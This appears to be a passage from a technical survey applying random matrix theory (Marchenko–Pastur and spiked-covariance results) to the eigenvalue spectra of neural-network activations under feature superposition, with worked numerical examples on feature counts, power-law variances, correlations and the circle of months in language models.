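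*Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* (Hu, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how the same dependence on shape can mislead researchers who judge how well a network layer has trained by how heavy-tailed the eigenvalue distribution of its weight matrix is. For random matrices, that distribution narrows as the matrix becomes less square. In the paper's example, the final layer of an image classifier has 512 by 100 weights, so it can look undertrained because of its proportions alone. The paper cuts every weight matrix into submatrices with the same proportions before comparing spectra. This method does not carry over directly to feature directions, because the number of columns of W is the unknown.

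### Do trained networks use random-looking directions?

Training does not choose feature directions at random, but random directions might still be a good approximation when many features share a large space. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, tested this on the toy autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues, with 10,000 equally important features and an average of 50 active at once. In narrow models, the features split into two groups, one with directions of similar, substantial length and the other with directions of almost zero length. Above a critical width, all features had directions of nearly the same length.

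The critical width grows in proportion to k log(n/k), where k is the number of active features. With 50 of 10,000 features active, this is about 265 dimensions, up to a constant factor. In a narrower layer, the spectrum would reflect only the features that the network represents, since a direction of zero length contributes nothing to C. If such a layer represents 3,000 of 10,000 possible features, the n in the Marchenko–Pastur formula is 3,000.

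Guo and colleagues could predict the loss on both sides of the transition without knowing any individual direction. They treated the interference on each readout as Gaussian noise, which is reasonable when it is the sum of many small overlaps. For r represented features, they set the mean squared overlap to

(r − d) / (d(r − 1))

They call the method a random projection approximation because this value tends to 1/d when r is much larger than d. But the formula gives the exact average for a tight frame, while independent random directions have a mean squared overlap of 1/d for any r. With 10,000 features in 500 dimensions, the two values differ by only 5%. So a good match between predicted and measured losses supports the view that there are many small, noise-like overlaps, but it is weak evidence about whether the spectrum is flat or has the Marchenko–Pastur width.

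Liu and colleagues measured the overlaps directly in similar autoencoders, which they trained with 1,000 features in 10 to 100 dimensions. They kept the models in strong superposition with a term that pushes the length of each direction toward 1. Among features whose directions were longer than 1, which tended to be the more frequent ones, the mean squared overlap was close to 1/d. When the features were about equally frequent, the squared overlaps also varied much less from pair to pair than those of random vectors.

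That pattern resembles an equal-angle tight frame, in which every pair of directions has the same absolute overlap. The equilateral triangle and regular tetrahedron are small examples. These frames can exist only if n is at most d(d + 1)/2, which is 500,500 in 1,000 dimensions, and even below that limit they don't exist for many combinations of n and d. Their spectra are flat, but those of random directions are not, even when the mean squared overlap is almost the same. The trained directions were therefore more regular than random ones, at least for the frequent features. When feature frequencies were very unequal, the directions lost this regularity, and their overlaps could vary more than those of random vectors.

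For real language models, Liu and colleagues used the output matrix, which has one row for each token (a word or piece of a word) and turns the final activations into scores for the next token. They treated each token as a feature, which their slides call a naive mapping. They scaled the rows to unit length and computed the overlap between every pair of rows in four families of open models, from Pythia with 70 million parameters to Qwen2.5 with 72 billion. The mean squared overlaps roughly followed 1/d, but the researchers did not fit a line because the data were too noisy.

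This agrees with random directions, but it would agree almost as well with a tight frame, whose mean squared overlap would be only 2% lower for 50,000 tokens in 1,000 dimensions.

The mean squared overlap can also stay close to its random value when one eigenvalue lies far outside the Marchenko–Pastur band. Suppose the 50,000 directions are random except that each has a cosine of 0.1 with one shared direction. The mean squared overlap rises by only about 8%, which would be hard to detect in noisy data. Yet the largest eigenvalue of the frame operator becomes about 500, ten times the mean eigenvalue, while the top of the Marchenko–Pastur band is at about 65. The participation ratio falls from 980 to about 910.

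Liu and colleagues expect the average overlap between tokens' output vectors to be slightly positive, whereas independent random directions would average zero. Many tokens can follow the same text, as "cats" and "dogs" can both follow "I like", and training tends to pull the output vectors of such tokens closer together.

Comparing the whole histogram of eigenvalues with the Marchenko–Pastur curve is a stricter test. Berlyand and colleagues did this for weight matrices in one trained image model. The curve fitted one projection matrix closely, and the fitted band covered 99.7% of the spectrum. For another, the fit was poor and the band covered 73%. The columns of these weight matrices need not be feature directions, so we can infer little about features from this result. It does show that training can leave one part of a network looking random while reorganising another.

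The assumption of equal variance is less well supported than the assumption of random directions. In the text that Liu and colleagues sampled, a token's frequency was roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the hundredth most common token appeared about a hundredth as often as the most common one. Features with frequencies like these would have very unequal variances, whatever their directions.

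## Features of unequal variance give a smooth decay

If the features of a layer occur as unevenly as words do, their variances can differ by factors of thousands. In the toy model of Liu and colleagues, feature i is active with a probability proportional to 1/i^α, where α sets how quickly the frequencies fall with rank. Setting α = 1 gives Zipf's law, the pattern of word frequencies in natural language. The variance of a rare feature is also almost exactly proportional to 1/i^α.

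Suppose the variances v_i differ, but the features are still uncorrelated and their directions still random. The variance no longer factors out of the sum for C, so high-variance features shape the spectrum more than low-variance ones.

### A law for any set of variances

Marchenko and Pastur's 1967 result already allowed for unequal variances. The band with two simple edges appears only when all the variances are equal, as *On the Strong Convergence of the Optimal Linear Shrinkage Estimator* (2013) notes. Jack Silverstein later simplified the general equation. Dobriban (2015), in *Efficient Computation of Limit Spectra of Sample Covariance Matrices*, states it for a limited number of samples of many variables. It also applies to C, with the d neurons as the samples and the n features as the variables.

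The unknown in the equation is a function m(z), called the Stieltjes transform, which encodes all the eigenvalues at once:

m(z) = (1/d) Σ_k 1/(λ_k − z)

The generalised Marchenko–Pastur equation, also called the Silverstein equation, links it to the feature variances:

z = −1/m + (1/d) Σ_i v_i / (1 + v_i m)

For every complex number z with a positive imaginary part, exactly one m with a positive imaginary part solves this equation. As z approaches a point λ on the real line, the imaginary part of m divided by π approaches the density of eigenvalues at λ. With equal variances the equation is quadratic in m and gives the ordinary Marchenko–Pastur density. With two different variances it is cubic, and most other cases require a numerical solution.

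As with equal variances, the theorem assumes random, independent entries of W and describes the limit of large n and d. It also requires the histogram of feature variances to settle into a fixed shape. In that limit, the spectrum depends only on the feature variances and the packing ratio.

Dobriban's analysis shows that when a layer has far fewer features than dimensions, two groups of features with different variances produce two separate bumps in the eigenvalue distribution. As the packing ratio rises, the bumps widen and can merge.

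### Strong features on a floor of weak ones

The equation has a simple approximate solution for a feature k that is much stronger than most others. Its eigenvalue lies near the point where m = −1/v_k, at which the feature's own term in the sum would become infinite. Leaving that term out and putting this value of m into the rest gives

λ_k ≈ v_k + (1/d) Σ_{i≠k} v_i / (1 − v_i/v_k)

Each feature i much weaker than feature k adds about v_i/d to the eigenvalue of k, which is the weak feature's average variance along any one direction. The eigenvalue of a strong feature is therefore its own variance plus a floor, about 1/d times the summed variance of the weak features. In directions that no strong feature occupies, the eigenvalue is just this floor.

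Fleig (2026), in *Spectral theory of large data with power-law latent features*, derived this result for variances that fall as a power of rank. Fleig tested a version that also includes the effect of limited sampling on simulated data with 300 features in 400 dimensions and 800 samples. For exponents of 1.5 and 2, the predicted isolated top eigenvalues were within a few standard errors of the simulated averages.

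The strong features, or the head, end roughly where a feature's own variance equals the floor made by all the weaker ones:

v_k = (1/d) Σ_{i>k} v_i

If the variances are proportional to 1/i^α, with α between 1 and 2, and n is very large, the solution is k ≈ (α − 1)d. In 1,000 dimensions, an exponent of 1.5 puts about 500 features in the head. When α is 1 or less, the summed variance grows without limit as features are added, so the head shrinks as n grows.

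### A hundred thousand features with variances 1/i

With d = 1,000, n = 100,000 and v_i = 1/i, the total variance is about 12.1. The features beyond the 150th account for about 6.5 of this, which makes a floor of 0.0065 when spread over 1,000 dimensions. The 150th feature has a variance of 0.0067, so about 150 features rise above the floor and the other 99,850 merge into it.

The full equation also becomes simple in this case. Each term in its sum equals 1/(i + m), and the sum is close to a logarithm:

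z ≈ −1/m + (1/d) ln(1 + n/m)

Solving it gives the eigenvalues in this table, along with those for ten times as many features.

| Rank | Variance of the feature with that rank | Eigenvalue, 100,000 features | Eigenvalue, 1,000,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.012 | 1.014 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.109 | 0.112 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.017 | 0.019 |
| 150 | 0.0067 | 0.013 | 0.015 |
| 300 | 0.0033 | 0.0084 | 0.011 |
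| 500 | 0.002 | 0.0063 | 0.0086 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0036 | 0.0059 |

The spectrum decays smoothly, bending gradually from the head into the floor with no step or gap. The 150th eigenvalue is still twice the floor, because the 150th feature adds its own variance to it. The floor also slopes, because random overlaps between weak features spread its eigenvalues out.

The bend affects any exponent fitted to the plot. The variances fall as 1/i, but between ranks 10 and 100 the eigenvalues fall roughly as the rank to the power −0.8. The floor adds almost the same amount to every eigenvalue, so it raises the small ones by a larger proportion.

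The number of features, n, has little effect on the spectrum. When n is much larger than d, it enters the equation only through the term ln(n)/d. Doubling n therefore raises every eigenvalue by about ln(2)/1,000, or 0.0007, which is about a tenth of the floor and too small to see at the top of the spectrum. Multiplying n by ten raises every eigenvalue by 0.0023.

Even in the head of the spectrum, a principal component can mix several features. Neighbouring features k and k + 1 differ in variance by about 1/k², and their overlap, typically 1/√d, couples them with a strength of about 1/(k√d). The coupling becomes as large as the difference when k is near √d, or about 30. Beyond that rank, the eigenvalues still follow the feature variances, but each component mixes several features of similar variance.

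Fleig found a similar limit in the simulated data, where sampling blurs the spectrum further. Eight eigenvalues were separate from the bulk when the exponent was 1, and seventeen when it was 2. Fleig leaves the theory of the crossover region open because each feature there competes with neighbours of nearly the same strength.

### The participation ratio mostly counts strong features

The participation ratio (PR) follows from the same sum of squared overlaps as before, except that the feature variances now weight each term. The eigenvalues add up to Σv_i, and the sum of their squares is

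Σλ_k² = Σ_i Σ_j v_i v_j (w_iᵀw_j)²

The terms with i = j add up to Σv_i², and the others to about ((Σv_i)² − Σv_i²)/d. Dividing everything by (Σv_i)² gives

1/PR = 1/d + (1 − 1/d)/n_eff ≈ 1/d + 1/n_eff

n_eff = (Σv_i)² / Σv_i²

The effective feature count n_eff is the participation ratio of the feature variances. It equals n when all variances are equal, which gives the earlier formula 1/PR ≈ 1/d + 1/n. Otherwise it is smaller than n, and can be far smaller.

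If feature i has variance 1/i, Σv_i is 12.09 and Σv_i² is 1.645, so n_eff is about 89 and PR is about 82. A layer with 89 equally strong features in random directions would have the same PR as this one, which has 100,000 features.

The strongest feature contributes 61% of Σv_i², and removing it would raise PR from 82 to about 160. Removing the 90,000 weakest features would only lower PR to 55. The weak features have more effect on the number of components needed to reach 90% of the variance, which is about 720 because the floor contains almost half of the total.

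The next table shows how n_eff and PR depend on the exponent α in 1,000 dimensions.

| Exponent α | n_eff, 100,000 features | PR, 100,000 features | n_eff, 1,000,000 features | PR, 1,000,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal variances) | 100,000 | 990 | 1,000,000 | 999 |
| 0.5 | 33,000 | 971 | 278,000 | 996 |
| 1 | 89 | 82 | 126 | 112 |
| 1.5 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 5.6 |

For exponents of 0.5 or less, n_eff is far larger than d, so PR stays close to d and the spectrum is nearly flat. For an exponent of 1.5, the sums converge, and PR would stay at about 5.6 even with infinitely many features. PR changes noticeably with n only near an exponent of 1, and even there a tenfold increase in n raises it by little more than a third.

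Fleig's simulations show the same contrast in the eigenvalues. In 400 dimensions with an exponent of 1.5, the top eigenvalues, scaled by the total variance, were nearly the same for 20, 300 and 16,000 features. With an exponent of 0.3 and 16,000 features, no eigenvalue separated from the bulk. Fleig also adds a third term, 1/N, to the formula for 1/PR when the covariance is estimated from N samples. That term assumes Gaussian feature values, which sparse features do not have.

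### When a power law in the variances survives

The head-and-floor picture is an approximation, but part of it has been proved. A random feature model multiplies its input by a random matrix and may then apply a nonlinear function to each entry of the result, like a single untrained network layer. Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026) proved in *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* that such a layer preserves the power-law exponent of its input. Here the input is the feature vector f, and the eigenvalues of its covariance Σ_f fall as j^−α.

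Their main theorem has several conditions. The exponent α must be greater than 1, the input must be Gaussian, the entries of W must be independent Gaussians, and the nonlinear function must be a polynomial of some degree p. The input also needs enough dimensions: at least d if p = 1, and slightly more than d^(1/p) otherwise. Then, with a probability that approaches 1 as d grows, the jth eigenvalue of the output is within constant factors of

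(log^(p−1)(j + 1) / j)^α

This holds for ranks up to the order of d/log^(p+1) d. If p is at least 2, the remaining eigenvalues also fall as j^−α, up to further logarithmic factors. The theorem applies to the uncentred second-moment matrix, but centring removes only one extra direction of variance and leaves the exponent unchanged.

Sparse features are far from Gaussian, because a Gaussian variable is almost never exactly zero. This does not matter for the linear code x = Wf, because the activation covariance W Σ_f Wᵀ depends on the features only through their covariance Σ_f. Paquette and colleagues proved the linear case separately for inputs with any distribution, including features that are zero 99.9% of the time, as long as n is at least d and the variances follow a power law with an exponent above 1. The rows of W must still be random and independent of one another, which training does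 not guarantee.

The proof of the linear case makes the head and floor picture rigorous. It first shows that the directions of the strongest features, up to a rank of order d/log d, are close enough to perpendicular to keep each eigenvalue between 0.5 and 1.5 times the corresponding variance. It then splits the weaker features into groups that double in size and shows that together they add at most a constant multiple of the smallest variance in the head. This last step requires α > 1, since otherwise the summed variance of the tail keeps growing with n. The theorem therefore does not cover the 1/i example, where α = 1.

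The shape of the distribution does matter with a nonlinear function such as the ReLU, and the evidence is less complete. Paquette and colleagues kept the covariance of the input fixed and replaced the Gaussian with other distributions, including random signs, a moderately heavy-tailed distribution and small photographs. With a ReLU, the spectra agreed to within a few percent. With a cubic function, they decayed alike, but the largest eigenvalue for random signs was only 0.30 times the Gaussian one. These are mild departures from a Gaussian compared with sparsity. The heavy-tailed distribution, a Student t with nine degrees of freedom, has an excess kurtosis of 1.2, compared with about 1,000 for a feature that takes the value 1 on one input in a thousand.

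The theorem also concerns very large layers, and exponents fitted in finite layers can differ from the input exponent. For an input exponent of 1.31, Paquette and colleagues fitted exponents between 1.06 and 1.17 after applying quadratic or cubic functions. They attribute the difference to the logarithmic factors, which develop slowly with rank. When they passed photographs through four random ReLU layers, the fitted exponent fell from 1.35 to 0.95. An exponent measured in a trained network or in the cortex may therefore differ from that of the features that produced it.

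### From token frequencies to a spectrum

Feature frequencies are easy to measure in language models, because each token can be treated as a feature. In *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings*, Huang, Fang and colleagues (2026) derived the spectrum of token embeddings from token frequencies to explain why training with 4-bit numbers can fail. They argue that rounding errors raise a noise floor that buries the small singular values, which they believe encode fine distinctions of meaning.

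Huang and colleagues assume that the kth most common token occurs with probability p_k proportional to k^−α, with α greater than 1, and that its embedding w_k has unit length and overlaps of order 1/√d with the other embeddings. The second-moment matrix of the embeddings is then the sum of p_k w_k w_kᵀ over the vocabulary, which has the same form as C, with token probabilities in place of feature variances. They conclude that the matrix's kth eigenvalue follows p_k, so the spectrum has the same power law as the token frequencies. For a finite sample of tokens, they find that the leading eigenvalues keep this power law while the rest form a flat floor.

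The conclusion about the leading eigenvalues agrees with the head-and-floor picture, but it cannot hold for all d eigenvalues. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a width of 768 and an exponent of 1, only about 130 tokens rise above the floor, and the rest are too rare to have their own eigenvalues. The claim of a flat floor is also weakly supported. Huang and colleagues replace the tail eigenvalues with their average and show that the error vanishes as d grows. But all the tail eigenvalues shrink toward zero in that limit, so the result does not show that they are close to one another relative to their size.

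This matrix differs from C in two ways. Huang and colleagues do not subtract the mean, and each position in a text has exactly one token, so the features are slightly negatively correlated. Neither difference has much effect here. Even the most common of 50,000 tokens would occur about 9% of the time, so its variance, p(1 − p), would be about 8% instead of 9%.

To test the derivation, Huang and colleagues trained a language model the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 768 dimensions. They report a "log-linear" decay in the singular values of matrices from its feedforward blocks and take this as support for the power law. By those blocks, the model has already mixed each token with its context, so tokens are no longer the only features. The result is therefore weak evidence that token frequencies alone caused the decay.

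The floor is the only part of such a spectrum that depends appreciably on the number of features, and it gives a poor estimate of that number. In the 1/i example, a 10% error in the floor changes the estimate of n by a factor of about two, even if the variances follow 1/i exactly down to the rarest feature. Noise with equal variance in every direction also raises the floor, so 0.0007 of noise would look the same as 100,000 additional features. A power-law spectrum can therefore reflect how often a layer's features occur but provide almost no information about how many there are.

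## When correlations between features show in the spectrum

Features often occur together. For example, a text that mentions December is more likely than most to mention Christmas. The feature covariance Σ_f then has nonzero off-diagonal entries, and C = W Σ_f Wᵀ is no longer a sum of separate contributions from each feature. To isolate the effect of these correlations, suppose for now that the feature directions are still random and every feature has variance 1. With uncorrelated features, the example layer, which has 100,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, has a bulk that runs from 81 to 121.

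### Each neuron acts as one sample of the features

Let Σ_f^(1/2) be the symmetric matrix whose square is Σ_f, and let A = W Σ_f^(1/2), so that C = AAᵀ. For any matrix A, the products AAᵀ and AᵀA have the same nonzero eigenvalues. Ivanov and colleagues use this fact to move between the frame operator WWᵀ and the table of overlaps WᵀW. Here it means that the nonzero eigenvalues of C are also those of the n by n matrix

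AᵀA = (1/d)(y₁y₁ᵀ + y₂y₂ᵀ + … + y_d y_dᵀ)

where y_k is row k of W, written as a column and multiplied by √d Σ_f^(1/2). If the entries of W are independent, with mean zero and variance 1/d, each y_k is a random vector whose covariance is Σ_f. The right-hand side is then what a statistician would compute to estimate the covariance of n variables from d samples. Each neuron supplies one sample.

The spectrum of the example layer therefore carries as much information about Σ_f as 1,000 samples of 100,000 variables, which are too few to reveal weak correlations.

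### The threshold for an outlier

Baik, Ben Arous and Péché worked out when a correlation becomes visible in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, which treats complex Gaussian samples. The threshold now carries their names. Baik and Silverstein (2004), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, proved it for a much wider class of distributions. Suppose that all eigenvalues of Σ_f equal 1 except for a few, and let ℓ be one of the exceptions. As n and d grow with a fixed ratio, ℓ produces an outlier above the bulk only if

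ℓ > 1 + √(n/d)

and the outlier then lies at

ℓ + (n/d) ℓ/(ℓ − 1)

If ℓ is above 1 but below the threshold, the largest eigenvalue of C stays at the edge of the bulk, where it would be without any correlation.

A simple source of a large ℓ is a group of g features in which every pair has correlation ρ. The group contributes one eigenvalue of 1 + (g − 1)ρ to Σ_f and g − 1 eigenvalues of 1 − ρ. Akama (2022), in *Correlation matrix of equi-correlated normal population*, uses an equivalent description for Gaussian variables, in which each one is a mixture of a shared part and a private part:

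f_i = √ρ s + √(1 − ρ) e_i

The shared variable s moves the activations along the sum of the group's directions. If the directions are random, the squared length of that sum is about g, so s adds a variance of about gρ along a single direction, much as one strong feature would.

In the example layer n/d is 100, so the threshold for ℓ is 11 and (g − 1)ρ must exceed 10. A group of 41 features with a correlation of 0.5 has ℓ = 21, which puts the outlier at 21 + 100 × 21/20 = 126. This can be split into three parts:

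126 = 101 + 20 + 5

The 101 is close to the variance along any direction in the layer, and the shared variable adds 20. The remaining 5 arises because the first principal component turns slightly away from the group's direction, toward directions in which unrelated features happen to overlap. At the threshold, the same sum is 101 + 10 + 10 = 121, which is the edge of the bulk.

The gap between the outlier and the bulk is ((g − 1)ρ − √(n/d))²/((g − 1)ρ), so it grows slowly at first as (g − 1)ρ rises above √(n/d). If (g − 1)ρ is 12, the outlier lies only 0.3 above the edge. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, the edge shifts by about 0.1 from one random draw of W to another, and an outlier at 126 shifts by about 0.8. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (Prakash and Martin, 2026) looks for outliers in shuffled weight matrices and allows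 for this movement of the edge before counting one.

Baik and Silverstein checked the formula on simulated data that correspond to 2,000 features in 1,000 dimensions. Σ_f had eigenvalues of 3 and 4 among many equal to 1, and the formula predicts outliers at 6 and 6.67 above a bulk that ends at 5.83. With Gaussian entries, the simulated outliers were at 5.85, just above the bulk's edge, and 6.40. With entries of +1 or −1, they were at 6.01 and 6.73. The formula is therefore useful at the size of a real layer if the directions are random.

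### What an outlier leaves open

The outlier depends on the group only through the product (g − 1)ρ, so very different groups produce the same one.

| Features in the group (g) | Correlation (ρ) | (g − 1)ρ | Largest eigenvalue of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | 10 | 121 (no outlier) |
| 41 | 0.2 | 8 | 121 (no outlier) |
| 21 | 1 | 20 | 126 |
| 41 | 0.5 | 20 | 126 |
| 201 | 0.1 | 20 | 126 |
| 2,001 | 0.01 | 20 | 126 |
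| 100,000 | 0.001 | 100 | 202 |

Eleven features that always rise and fall together produce no visible outlier in the spectrum, but a correlation of 0.001 shared by every feature in the layer produces one far from the bulk. A single uncorrelated feature with a variance of 21 would also produce an outlier, with an eigenvalue of 126.

When variables are observed directly, the leading eigenvector can show which ones are correlated. Akama studied the daily returns of 429 large American companies from 2012 to 2021. For an equally correlated group, the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix divided by the number of variables approaches the correlation ρ as the group grows. In the stock data that ratio was 0.38, while a slower method that tracks the correlation day by day gave an average of 0.29. The matching eigenvector has one entry per company, so it identifies the companies whose returns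 move together. In a layer, the corresponding eigenvector has one entry per neuron. It points roughly along the sum of the group's feature directions, and it doesn't show how many features are in the group, because the sum of 21 random directions looks like the sum of 2,001 when both are scaled to unit length.

Adding unrelated features can hide a correlated group. The 41 features with a correlation of 0.5 have (g − 1)ρ = 20, which exceeds the threshold of 10 for 100,000 features and produces an outlier. With a million features the threshold rises to about 32, and the outlier can no longer be distinguished from the bulk.

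The participation ratio is not very sensitive to such groups. For random directions, the earlier formula 1/PR ≈ 1/d + 1/n_eff still holds if we compute n_eff from the eigenvalues of Σ_f instead of the feature variances. The group of 41 lowers PR by about 0.04, from 990.10 to 990.06. Weak correlations across the whole layer lower it much more. If all 100,000 features had pairwise correlations of 0.1, n_eff would fall to about 100 and PR to about 90.

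### Many groups and unequal variances

The threshold assumes that only a few eigenvalues of Σ_f differ from 1. A single group of 40 features with a correlation of 0.5 between them would give an outlier at about 126. But if all the features are divided into 2,500 such groups, there are no outliers. The generalised Marchenko–Pastur equation then yields a single bulk that has widened from 81–121 to about 54–186. Its participation ratio is about 903, the same as 9,300 uncorrelated features of equal variance would give.

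Unequal variances also raise the threshold. Bai and Yao (2008), in *Limit theorems for sample eigenvalues in a generalized spiked population model*, extended the result to a background of features with any variances v_i. An eigenvalue ℓ of Σ_f that is larger than all of them makes an outlier only if

(1/d) Σ_i v_i²/(ℓ − v_i)² < 1

When every feature has variance 1, this condition reduces to ℓ > 1 + √(n/d). If half of the 100,000 features had variance 0.5 and half 1.5, the threshold would rise from 11 to about 12.6. The previous section's formula for a strong feature gives the position of the outlier, with ℓ in place of the feature's variance.

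When variances fall off as a power of rank, the idea of an outlier is much less useful. In the example with variances 1/i, a feature of rank 10,000 has a variance of 0.0001. If a hundred such features were perfectly correlated, their shared component would have a variance of 0.01, the same as the hundredth strongest feature. It would add one eigenvalue of about 0.017 to a curve that already passes smoothly through that value. The group would need about 10,000 perfectly correlated members to stand above the strongest feature.

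### Features that exclude one another

Some features rarely or never occur together. A word does not refer to both March and June, and a text is rarely about both marine biology and abstract algebra. Even features that never occur together are only weakly correlated if they are sparse. Two features that are each active on 0.1% of inputs would both be active on one input in a million if they were independent. If they are never active together, their correlation is about −0.001.

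The most extreme case in the example layer is a set of 1,000 features, exactly one of which is active on each input. Their sum is constant, so Σ_f has an eigenvalue of zero in the direction of their sum. The set's other 999 eigenvalues rise from 1 to about 1.001, far below the threshold of 11. More generally, a group of g features with equal negative correlations cannot have an eigenvalue above g/(g − 1), which is at most 2.

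The zero eigenvalue doesn't show in the spectrum either. Baik and Silverstein proved that when there are more features than dimensions, eigenvalues of Σ_f below 1 don't affect the positions of the extreme eigenvalues. With fewer features than dimensions, a small enough eigenvalue can produce an outlier below the bulk. In their simulation with the equivalent of 1,000 features in 2,000 dimensions, an eigenvalue of 0.1 in Σ_f produced a separate eigenvalue at about 0.044, below a bulk that started at 0.086. With 2,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the same eigenvalue produced no outlier. Superposition therefore removes the evidence of exclusion from the spectrum, at least when the feature directions don't depend on which features exclude each other.

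### When the directions follow the correlations

Training adjusts the feature directions to the correlations between features. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, found that networks trained on similar data develop similar patterns of interference, which independent random directions would not produce.

Two features are enough to see what this does to the spectrum. Let both have variance v, let their correlation be ρ and let κ be the cosine of the angle between their directions. The two eigenvalues are

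v(1 + ρ)(1 + κ) and v(1 − ρ)(1 − κ)

The correlation ρ between two features and the cosine κ between their directions affect the spectrum in the same way. For example, two uncorrelated features whose directions have a cosine of 0.5 have the same spectrum as two features with a correlation of 0.5 and perpendicular directions. The total variance is 2v(1 + ρκ), so it grows when positively correlated features point in similar directions and shrinks when they point in opposite ones.

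For a group of g features, the largest eigenvalue is v(1 + (g − 1)ρ)(1 + (g − 1)κ). In the example layer, 11 features with random directions and a correlation of ρ = 0.3 have ℓ = 4, which is below the threshold of 11, so they produce no outlier. If every pair of their directions also has a cosine of κ = 0.3, the product of the two factors is 16, which is above the threshold and gives an outlier at about 123.

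Elhage and colleagues trained small models to see which arrangement networks learn. In a correlated set, all features were active on the same inputs, but their sizes were drawn independently. Two rare features in such a set have a correlation of about 0.75. In an anticorrelated set, only one feature could be active at a time. When two pairs of the same kind shared two dimensions, the models placed the features of a correlated pair at right angles and those of an anticorrelated pair in opposite directions, where the ReLU can remove the interference.

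Three correlated pairs can also have perpendicular members in two dimensions, but then some features from different pairs are less than 60 degrees apart. In the models, the six features instead form a hexagon in which the members of each pair are neighbours, 60 degrees apart, so κ is 0.5. One pair alone would have very unequal eigenvalues, about 2.6v and 0.1v. But the three pairs are copies of one another turned by 120 degrees, so the inequalities cancel and the spectrum is flat despite the strong correlation. Both eigenvalues of the layer are about 4.1v, compared with 3v for a hexagon of uncorrelated features.

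As the features became less sparse, the model collapsed pairs of features a and b into their principal component, (a + b)/√2, and dropped (a − b)/√2. For rare features, the component it kept has seven-eighths of the pair's variance. The pairs collapsed one at a time. None had collapsed when features were active on at most about 5% of inputs, one had between 5% and 15%, two between 15% and 20%, and all three between 25% and 50%. Above 50%, the solution was equivalent to PCA. Elhage and colleagues concluded that PCA and superposition trade off, with stronger correlation favouring PCA and greater sparsity favouring superposition.

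When a pair collapses, the layer loses the information that distinguishes a from b. The n that matters for the spectrum is then smaller than the number of input features.

A larger model kept its features separate but had an uneven spectrum. It stored two sets of ten correlated features in ten dimensions, and each set formed its own nearly perpendicular basis. If the sums of the two sets point in perpendicular directions and features within a set have a correlation of 0.75, the eigenvalues are 8v twice and 0.5v eight times, where v is the variance of each feature. The participation ratio is about 3, although the model represents 20 features and uses all ten dimensions. Elhage and colleagues suggested that PCA might be sound on a subset of inputs where only one set is active, because the features in that set are nearly perpendicular. PCA on all inputs would mostly return the directions of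 the two sums.

### Ten thousand words in a bottleneck

These correlations were artificial. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Lucas Prieto and colleagues instead used as features the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out common ones such as prepositions. Each sample was a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, and a feature had the value 1 if its word appeared anywhere in the block. They trained the autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues on 1.6 million samples. It reconstructs f as ReLU(WᵀWf + b), with a learned bias b.

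Prieto and colleagues showed that interference, usually described as noise that the ReLU has to filter out, can also be useful. Suppose two features always have the same value and the layer has one dimension. The network can represent both features with the same vector, with squared length 1/2, so that each reconstruction gets half of its value from the feature itself and half from the other feature. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

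The general case starts from an autoencoder without the ReLU, whose best solution makes WᵀW the projection P onto the d strongest principal components of the features. If Σ_f has rank d or less, the projection loses nothing, and the interference on feature i equals (1 − P_ii)f_i. This interference is proportional to the signal and adds to the feature's own contribution, P_ii f_i, to reconstruct f_i. Prieto and colleagues use the term "linear superposition" for overlapping features that a linear decoder can recover.

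The rows of W are perpendicular unit vectors that span the d strongest components, so the activation spectrum (the eigenvalues of C) consists of exactly the d largest eigenvalues of Σ_f. With random directions, all the weaker components would add a floor to the spectrum. Because the frame operator WWᵀ is the identity, the feature directions form a tight frame, and the spectrum's shape comes entirely from the variances and correlations of the features.

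An autoencoder with a ReLU need not learn this solution, but weight decay, a training penalty on the squared size of the weights, pushes it that way. A network that filters interference needs directions of about unit length, so its squared weights add up to about n, while the projection's add up to only d. For 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, these sums are about 10,000 and 1,000.

The experiments support this argument. With 200 dimensions, the learned directions formed clusters of related words, such as verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but reappeared with weight decay. In a smaller test with 12 features whose correlations ran in a circle, the ReLU network matched the linear solution when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions it arranged the features in opposite pairs, and with 12 it gave each feature its own dimension.

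Both mechanisms can work on the same word. The network reconstructed "Beatles" poorly when that word was the only input. It did much better on real samples, because related words contributed to the reconstruction. Interference improved the reconstruction in 81% of the validation samples that contained "Beatles". When the related words appeared without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false positive.

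In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words to the chosen standard of accuracy. Another 4,073 words needed a non-linear decoder, and about 5,400 were in neither group. Words with poor reconstructions still formed sensible clusters, so meaningful clusters of directions are weak evidence that a layer stores each feature accurately.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to language models. A block of 20 paragraphs contains many related words, which makes correlations stronger than at a single position in a text. The researchers also found the clusters and the circle of months in a two-layer transformer, but they had trained it to report which words had appeared so far, a task close to the autoencoder's. They do not yet have a full mathematical account of when each mechanism dominates.

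### The circle of months

Correlations may also explain why language models place the months of the year on a circle in calendar order, which looked like a problem for superposition. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that this order is important structure that a list of sparse features and their correlations would miss. If any nearly perpendicular arrangement were good enough, there would be no reason for March to lie between February and April.

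Prieto and colleagues found the circle of months in the data before any training. In the Wikipedia samples, January appears more often with February and December than with August, and PCA on the 12 month variables gives a circle. A network with 1,000 dimensions learned directions for the months that form the same circle. A linear decoder recovered the months with 98% of their variance explained, although no two of their directions were perpendicular. The direction for "Christmas" lies on the same side as December's, so December helps to reconstruct "Christmas". If all 12 months appear in a sample, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancel.

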